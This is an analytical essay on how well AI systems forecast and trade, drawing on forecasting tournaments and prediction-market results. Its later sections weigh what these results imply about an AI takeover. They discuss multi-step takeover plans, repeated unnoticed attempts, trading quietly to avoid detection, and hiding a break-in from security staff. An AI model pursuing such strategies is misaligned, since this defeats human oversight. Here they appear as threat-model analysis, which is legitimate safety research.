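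In a three-week contest, a model with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be excellent for a fund, has an expected t-statistic of 2 × √(3/52), or about 0.5. To expect a t-statistic of 2, it would need a ratio above 8. Luck can also produce large returns in that time. A leveraged position in cryptocurrencies can easily have a volatility of 100% a year, which is about 24% over three weeks. If six models with no skill traded independently at that volatility, the best would typically finish about 30% up, before costs.

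They probably wouldn't trade independently, either, since the main cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. In a month when prices rise, the winner may be the model that borrowed most, so a fair benchmark would be a trader who bought the same coins with the same leverage and held them.

Academic tests on live prices, such as *AI-Trader*, also include too few separate bets to show reliably whether a model has an edge if they last only weeks, and tests that send no real orders leave out market impact. Running many copies of a model at once doesn't help much, because all the copies trade on the same price movements. Their results show how consistent the model is, not whether it has an edge. Forecasting tournaments come closer to providing enough separate bets because their questions can be largely unrelated, such as an election in Nepal and the price of petrol in the United States.

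### Parity with superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, and found that most experts did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who were consistently good at forecasting and called them superforecasters. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems answer questions about future events and are scored once the answers are known.

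On ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Even the best forecasters are far from perfect, since someone could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to each of a list of events that all then happened.

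The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was slightly less accurate than the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would put it at least that far behind 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15.

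A p-value of 0.15 does not establish parity, and humans could well still be ahead. Still, the result came roughly when expected. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, extended the trend and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had claimed parity on ForecastBench even earlier, but its comparison used questions that had already been settled, where leaks are harder to rule out.

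The human data is limited, because thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions only once, in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since, so the institute adjusts for difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally work in teams and keep revising their forecasts, whereas those in the test worked largely alone. The objection is fair, although ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which already captures some of the benefit of a group. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison much more informative.

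### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus has more recent human data, because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same week. In its spring 2026 tournament, it gave 99 questions to ten professionals and 173 bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

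Metaculus then compared the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. It picked those ten by their results on a separate set of questions, which deals with the problem of lucky winners: a bot that got into the team by luck had to start again in the comparison. For a question with the answer yes, the score is

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave an event 70%, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots score −15.

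| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its interval is approximate, derived from the reported p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 is like giving 57% to an event the professionals gave 70%, while −1.25 is like giving it 69%. So the bots were far behind in mid-2025 and had almost caught up by early 2026. The further change between spring and summer could easily be due to chance.

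Nobody can say yet which team is better. Given the spread of the spring results, establishing a lead of 1.25 points at the usual statistical standard would take roughly 850 shared questions, or more than eight such tournaments, and the bots will have changed completely before then.

The best people still do better than the best individual bots. In the summer ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Averaging works when the members make different mistakes, but it can't make up for most of them being weak.

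Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's July 2026 article *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus users then gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but described such standings as closer to exhibition results than a strict head-to-head test. That seems right, since the Preseen bot that came third in spring was in fortieth place early in the summer. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

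In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments both provide good evidence that they equal the best humans, but there isn't yet good evidence that they beat them.

Alexander also lists conditional questions as a weakness of AI systems. These ask how one event would change the chances of another, such as whether a Democratic victory would make a stock market crash more likely. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This matters for judging strategy, because choosing between two plans means predicting what would happen under each. Prices and tournaments mostly show what happened under the plan somebody chose. The institute is therefore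 testing forecasters on the computer strategy game *Freeciv*, where it can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch the results.

Forecasters have also struggled to predict AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within a few months.

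### Thirty-five dollars on Kalshi

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. The largest are Kalshi and Polymarket. Traders can make money directly from better forecasts. For example, a contract that costs 30 cents is a good purchase for anyone who correctly thinks the event is 40% likely.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is the founder's own account, which Alexander says he believes.

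Turning $35 into $2 million is a gain of about 57,000-fold, or nearly sixteen doublings, one every two weeks. In a series of fair bets, gamblers on average end with what they started with, however they vary their stakes, so the chance of doing this by luck is at most about one in 57,000. If a million people each gambled $35 as boldly as possible, up to about 17 could be expected to reach $2 million, and we would be more likely to hear about them than about the others.

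If the founder's figures are accurate, though, skill explains them much better than luck does, because Preseen isn't a random member of such a crowd. Few companies build these systems, and two of Preseen's bots finished second and fifth in Metaculus's spring bot tournament, which didn't count profits on Kalshi. Its bot also beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance.

It is less clear what kind of skill this shows. A human expert may need hours to find and value a mispriced contract, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can look at hundreds of markets every week. Suppose Preseen's system traded in 200 a week. Over thirty weeks, $2 million comes to about $330 a market, which a good human forecaster might also earn. The system's advantage could come mostly from covering more markets than a person can.

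Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again, which would turn the $2 million into something like $200 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were beginning to compete for the rest. Farmer expected this process to take years or decades, but on Kalshi it seems to have taken months. The market is small, and bets that pay off within days let a successful trader's capital grow very fast.

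### Why a good forecaster may not make money

A forecaster can do well in a tournament by being accurate, but can expect to profit in a market only by being more accurate than the price. If a contract costs 70 cents and the event really is 70% likely, a forecaster who answers 70% gets an excellent tournament score but can't expect to profit from trading the contract.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, and participants are usually shown the platform's probability from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well such copying would score. On these questions, ForecastBench's own test models scored about 51.5 without the platform's probability, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting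 that probability unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entries were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days more recent and harder to beat. Even so, three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price they were shown.

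*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models added almost no information to a busy market's price, and the amount didn't grow with model size. Human superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though in only one round.

Two of Dominus's 527 entries were possible exceptions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Tested alone, each beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus did his analysis, so it's reasonable to test each alone, without correcting for the other entries. Cassi's average squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's. If better judgement explains all of that, its forecasts differed from the price by about 15 percentage points (0.15² is about 0.022), which is like buying contracts worth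 45 cents for 30 cents.

Gaps that wide would be very surprising on a busy market, but traders couldn't have acted on most of these. Of the four platforms that supply the questions, only Polymarket takes real money. Metaculus publishes a combined forecast, which nobody can buy or sell. Beating a crowd of volunteers is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that a model could beat people who lose money when they are wrong.

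The market is harder to beat on interest rates, because traders have a great deal of money at stake. According to Good Judgment's summary, the Financial Times compared an AI forecaster with the market on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024 and found that the AI only matched the market. Its written reasoning for one meeting included a statement that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. A trader who used the same method would make no profit and still have to pay trading fees.

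All these averages cover every question in a set, but a trader can choose which questions to bet on. A system that forecasts less accurately than the market on ninety questions out of a hundred could still make money on the other ten, if it can identify them. Preseen may have earned money on Kalshi this way, and a tournament that requires an answer to every question would largely fail to measure this skill.

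### FutureSearch and the stock market

FutureSearch told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio. Schwarz said that FutureSearch published a ranking of stocks in August 2025, based on forecasts of each company's business results, and that the portfolio looked "extremely good" ten months later.

This is much stronger evidence than a backtest because FutureSearch published the ranking in advance, so it couldn't choose its favourites after seeing the results. But cash would be a better benchmark than the stock market for a market-neutral portfolio. A published ranking also incurs no trading costs.

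Ten months is also a short record. If the 25% is the total advantage over that time and the portfolio's volatility was 15% a year, the t-statistic is 25 / (15 × √(10/12)), or about 1.8. At 30% volatility, which is possible for a portfolio concentrated in a few stocks, it is about 0.9. The result is promising, but a company would be less likely to mention a portfolio that had lost 25%. Schwarz himself concluded only that the record shows one method of forecasting was good ten months ago.

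Schwarz was even more cautious about prediction markets. Alexander had heard that FutureSearch beat Kalshi and Polymarket by margins similar to its lead over the stock market. Schwarz said the company had made hundreds of trades on those sites. Once a week, he said, it chose from busy geopolitical markets those where its forecast differed most from the price. He added that its profits "fluctuate wildly" because the sample is so small.

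Schwarz thinks forecasting skill generally has little to do with trading profit. He says most of the AI systems making money on Polymarket are market makers, arbitrageurs, or programs that trade on news before others react. They exploit how the market works and don't predict the future any better than it does. He thinks the same is true of most of finance. Hedge funds hired human superforecasters long before AI could compete with them, and he sees no clear evidence that they beat the market.

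This explanation is convenient for a company that sells forecasts instead of trading on them, but it fits the record of the fast trading firms, which earn billions with very little foresight. It also leaves open how much money people are quietly making from good forecasts. Schwarz once spoke to a hedge fund that traded on bitcoin's volatility in the first 300 seconds after alarming news, such as a drone strike. The fund's only advantage was that it judged faster than others whether the news mattered. Nobody looking at bitcoin prices would have noticed this advantage, and the fund had every reason not to publish it.

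## Whether market results say anything about AI takeover

If Schwarz is right that forecasting skill has little to do with trading profit, small profits reveal little about how well a machine can plan. Still, markets offer huge rewards for outwitting other people, and firms have spent decades building machines to collect them. A sceptic about AI takeover could argue as follows:

1. Markets pay very well for strategic competence, so machines that had a lot of it would make large and lasting profits there.
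2. Machines have mostly earned thin edges that soon faded.
3. Machines therefore have little strategic advantage over opponents who are trying to beat them.
4. Taking over the world would require a far bigger advantage, so an AI is unlikely to manage it.

Most machine traders fit the description, though Medallion doesn't. The claim about pay is weak because markets reward traders for being better than other traders, however good they all are. The conclusion also depends on future machines resembling the ones that have traded so far.

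The Grossman–Stiglitz model predicts thin edges when capable traders can all buy the same analysis, but mediocre machines would also earn thin edges. Suppose thin edges are 90% likely if machines are weak strategists and 80% likely if they are strong ones. Someone who starts at 50% should raise the probability that machines are weak to only 53%. These figures are invented, but the shift is small whenever the two likelihoods are close.

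### Long-term plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman made a related argument in 2022 that doesn't depend on markets. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much else, but doubted that it would have much of an advantage in long-term strategy. Sophisticated methods gain less over rules of thumb as predictions reach further ahead. Elaborate weather models are far better than simple ones over a few days, but over longer periods historical averages do about as well.

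They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to take over would have to beat future people equipped with powerful AI tools, not just people as they are today.

The market record seems to support this, since Medallion's short-term trades did much better than the slower trades of its sister funds. But Barak and Edelman class picking stocks for next week as a short-term goal, where they expect machines to be strong. If machines earn little on weekly trades, a long horizon can't be the main reason. Share prices are hard to predict largely because other traders have already acted on whatever was predictable, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a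 research group that studies the future of AI, calls markets "anti-inductive" because people look for patterns and respond to them, so the patterns don't last.

Barak and Edelman use Swedish army entrance tests as evidence about human leaders. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of large companies and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

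AI Impacts replies that the Swedish scores could reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma. Selection alone could also produce them. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which is cognitive ability, and companies hire people whose total is three standard deviations above average. Those people will average only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean on each trait. The scores are therefore compatible with cognitive ability mattering as much as any other trait. An AI might also exceed the human range in several traits at once.

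Chaos limits some skills much more than others. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can do better. Chess programs have shown that the best human players were far from perfect. In pinball, a small error in the ball's estimated position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so measuring it a thousand times more accurately lets a player predict only about four bounces further ahead.

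Control can partly replace prediction. Good pinball players can react faster, or hit the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the table, even when they can't predict its path. Similarly, a government doesn't have to foresee every crisis of the next decade if it responds to each one better than its opponents do, and an AI could revise a long plan at every step. AI Impacts concludes that chaos reduces the advantage of intelligence without bringing it close to zero, though nobody has measured how much would remain. It also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

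The chaos argument must also fit what people have achieved. The world was no easier to predict in 1500 than it is now, yet Barak and Edelman themselves credit the scientific revolution with a roughly 10,000-fold increase in world output. They attribute this more to shared knowledge than to individual brilliance. But AI systems can copy what they know to each other, so they might gain even more from sharing than people did.

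Barak and Edelman also expect long-term planners to be hard to train. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner reaches the reward at the end of a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, but at the end of a 100-step task in only about one in 38,000. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way. Before 2022, reinforcement learning succeeded mostly in games, but it has since spread well beyond them.

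### How much room there is above human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, powerful technologies that people can keep under control. They argue that human limitations leave machines less room to outperform people in most real tasks than in chess. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that no method can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events.

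Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that forecasting ability must have a limit, but that there is no reason to place it at the human level. He suggested that the same reasoning would have set the limit at professional pundits in 1980 and at individual superforecasters in 2010. Better forecasters or better methods later surpassed both groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant a fixed limit on forecasting accuracy, since better polling would help everyone forecast elections and people will use AI too. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the information in the data.

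This makes the prediction difficult to test, because a team that copies an AI's forecast can't lose to it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that counting "people plus AI" as the human side makes the claim true by definition. It cites chess, where Garry Kasparov championed teams of people and computers from 1998, but the human partner had become useless by about 2013. A fair test of forecasting would fix the human team's tools in advance, or check whether adding people to an AI system still improves its forecasts.

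The same essay mentions protein structure prediction, in which accuracy had plateaued at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. A long plateau in human performance is therefore weak evidence of a natural limit. Political forecasting differs from protein structure prediction, though, because voters and governments sometimes respond to forecasts.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. His scale gives an average person 0, the best AI forecasting system 30, professional superforecasters 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. The world's best team, Samotsvety, scores 40 to 50. He then asked where AI would end up if its final lead over people matched some earlier improvement. The first three columns of the table give his results for a prediction market at 50%. The last column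 translates them into forecasts a well-calibrated AI might make.

| Improvement used for comparison | AI's highest score | Average forecast for events that happen | Equivalent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% |

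Even an improvement from 50% to 54% would be very valuable to a trader. Suppose an AI answers 64% to half of such questions and 36% to the other half, and the events happen as often as it predicts. Events it rated at 64% then make up 64% of those that happen, so its average forecast for events that happen is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. If contracts that pay $1 when an event happens sell for 50 cents, they are actually worth 64 or 36 cents, so the AI can expect to make 14 cents on each one until its own trades move the price. Strategists could also gain a lot from such forecasts if they had many decisions to make.

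Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI will go far beyond the best people. His estimates are very rough. He converted between scoring systems with some help from AI, and treated a partly logarithmic scale as if equal steps meant equal progress.

Daniel Reeves, who helped run a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. The study found that markets were 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film revenues. Alexander objects that sports leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep games close. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professionals' average squared error was 0.13 lower than the error from always answering 50%. For sports markets, the difference was only 0.04.

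Reeves also thinks the answer matters much less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things even if forecasting is an exception, and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. A machine's failure to dominate Candy Land would not show that it was bad at engineering.

In recent tournaments, the best AI systems have performed about as well as the best people. This doesn't yet favour either side, because a system that will stop at the human level looks the same on reaching it as one that will go further.

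### Efficient prices as a picture of superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, use markets to make it seem more formidable. On their site If Anyone Builds It, they suggest thinking of a superintelligence the way economists think of the price of a heavily traded stock. The price may be wrong, but an ordinary investor can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

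Relative efficiency means that a person should not expect to predict the mistakes of a much more capable mind. Aliens with far better science might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but it would be silly to expect them to guess 10% too low because they had forgotten how light hydrogen is. If a person can think of that, so can they. The same applies to actions. When the former world champion Magnus Carlsen makes a chess move that looks bad to a beginner, the beginner should suspect that the move is good. People overlook this when they plan to defeat a superintelligence with a trick that an ordinary human opponent would see coming.

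Comparing AI to a market explains well what it would mean to be much smarter than a person, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build such an AI. A market price has no goals and takes no action. It is hard to beat because thousands of traders compete to correct it, and a single AI would be in the position of one of those traders. Individual trading programs have been much easier to fool than the market as a whole, and Sarao made millions by correctly predicting the mistakes of faster programs.

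In a discussion of *We shouldn't fear superintelligence*, one commenter argues that markets are intelligent. Another replies that they are only mildly intelligent compared with what could exist, and gives the example of a market among 15 housecats. Trading can combine what participants know, but it would not enable the cats to conceive of a steam engine.

An AI could make obvious errors and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which the chess program Stockfish overvalues extra pieces that even beginners can see are useless. Stockfish still easily beats every human player. A predictable flaw helps an opponent only if the opponent can create situations that expose it, as Sarao did.

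### How a takeover would differ from trading

Trading profit measures a trader's lead over rivals. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) considers how market efficiency might change as more traders are AI systems. If all traders were equally superhuman, prices would be very accurate and nobody would earn much beyond the cost of trading. People might have stopped competing long before then. This greatly weakens the sceptical argument, but there is some reassurance in the possibility that an AI attempting a takeover would also face equally capable AIs. That would help only if they opposed it, and the hidden overlap between quant funds in August 2007 shows that systems built separately can still act alike.

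Markets also remove easy gains, because anyone who notices a mistake can make money by correcting it. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* calls financial markets the usual example of a system without "civilisational inadequacy", a society's failure to act on things it could know. Elsewhere, the person who notices a mistake may gain nothing by fixing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology at enormous cost. An AI might therefore find bigger opportunities outside markets, which also weakens the sceptical argument. But some opportunities remain only because many organisations would have to agree before anyone could benefit, and an AI might not be able to get them to agree.

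Traders mostly buy, sell and wait, while an AI attempting a takeover could also persuade, steal or use force. Even in markets, traders can profit by doing more than forecasting. For example, a short seller can bet against a weak company and then publish its problems, which helps bring the price down. Trading results provide little evidence about how good machines are at these other kinds of action.

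The evidence on persuasion is disputed. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, and point out how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment barely tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Defenders would also have more options than traders do, such as cutting off an AI's electricity or arresting its accomplices. The wider range of actions on both sides therefore makes the market record less relevant, but doesn't clearly make a takeover easier.

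Sceptics have a stronger argument about the number of attempts. A trader who is right 50.75% of the time can get rich over a million bets because no single loss matters much. At that success rate per step, a plan with twenty steps that must all work has about one chance in 780,000. Even at 90% a step, the chance is only 12%. Success in trading is therefore poor evidence that an AI could carry out a takeover. This objection would be weaker if failed attempts went unnoticed, since ten independent attempts at 12% each would give a 73% chance that at least one succeeded. A careful planner would also prepare alternatives for the steps most likely to fail.

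Market impact makes each further purchase of a share less profitable, whereas power can become more valuable as it accumulates. An investor who goes from 49% to 51% of a company's votes can then choose its directors, and a government that captures the courts finds it easier to break other rules. A small lead could therefore grow in politics when it would have faded in a market, which counts against the sceptical argument. However, rivals often unite against whoever is becoming too strong, which partly matches the effect of market impact.

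### What a system far ahead of its rivals could earn

The trading record comes almost entirely from contests between firms of roughly similar ability. Medallion may be an exception, but the fund's size is limited, so its returns don't show how much its forecasts could earn. One suggestion in online debates is that a far more capable AI could make 2% a day by anticipating other traders' moves. At that rate, $1 million would become $147 million after a year, about $22 billion after two and more than $3 trillion after three. Others reply that the AI's own trades would exhaust the gains.

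The square-root law gives a rough idea of where the growth would stop. A program that knew for certain that a share with $1 billion of daily trading was about to rise by 2% could make about $1.6 million by buying a tenth of the day's volume. If it found a hundred such movements every trading day, it would make about $160 million a day, or $40 billion a year, before the cost of closing its positions. A fund growing at 2% a day would reach $8 billion in less than two years, and would then need to earn $160 million a day to keep growing at that rate.

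The system could earn more by trading in more markets, or by using private data to work out the result of a drug trial before it is announced. It could also keep its edge for a long time if nobody else could copy its methods. But the other traders would notice that they kept losing and, like Ann and Ben, would have good reason to refuse its bets. Market makers would widen their spreads or withdraw. The system might therefore earn most over the years by trading little enough to stay unnoticed.

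An income of $40 billion a year would pay for many computers and employees, which could matter in a takeover, but it wouldn't be a decisive strategic advantage. Trading volume and other people's willingness to trade limit this income. A system that reached that limit might be able to plan far better than we could infer from its profits.

### Problems that don't adapt

AI's record in mathematics looks very different from its record in markets. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. AI also solved a Millennium Problem in 2026. In July 2026, Reeves wrote in AGI Friday that the newest models were rapidly surpassing the best humans at much of mathematics and coding.

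A model could be superhuman at mathematics and still earn nothing in a market. A conjecture stays the same while a program tries to prove it, so the program can make a thousand attempts and keep the only one that works. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so developers can reward a model for correct answers without waiting years for an outcome. And unlike a trading pattern, which weakens as rivals copy it, a proof remains valid however many people use it.

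These successes are strong evidence that human ability isn't an upper limit, but they don't show that a machine can out-plan people who respond to it. A takeover would involve both fixed problems and people who respond. Finding a software flaw is fairly similar to mathematics, because the software stays the same until someone repairs it. Hiding the break-in from security staff who are looking for it is more like trading. An AI with only modest strategic ability might try to finish the technical work before anyone could respond.

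### What a better test would need

A trading record reflects planning, but also speed, data, capital and luck. To isolate planning, researchers would need opponents of known strength. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about forecasting, which has no absolute scale, so testers have to compare forecasters with each other. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI would have to beat people with good AI tools to take control, so the opponents should include such people.

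Handicaps could measure an AI's lead. *If Anyone Builds It* describes Carlsen's advantage over an ordinary player as the ability to win with fewer pieces, and the best chess programs can now give top players a handicap worth about 2.4 pawns. In a strategy game, researchers could reduce an AI's starting resources until it won only half its games. About two hundred games would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

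A test of an AI's strategic competence should give both sides the same information and enough time to use it, so that a faster data feed can't decide the result. Researchers should also change the rules or replace some opponents partway through, without warning, so that the AI has to work out what to do next by itself. People had to do this at Renaissance in 2020, when conditions changed and its hedging models failed.

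Finally, the game should reward plans that look bad at first and pay off many moves later. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) shows why researchers need to examine the moves as well as the score. Its AI agents traded over several rounds in experimental prediction markets and seemed to understand some of the strategy. But telling them to maximise their payoff over all future rounds changed nothing, and their trades didn't fit a forward-looking plan. The study concludes that these agents couldn't plan ahead, although a stronger system might.

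*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that business simulations don't test foresight about uncertain events, because their payoffs are known. It instead uses a tournament about real ventures whose outcomes nobody knew in advance. But real ventures take a long time, and researchers can't rerun one to see what a different decision would have done. They would need simulations to measure planning, and real ventures to test whether the same skill works when nobody has designed the rules.
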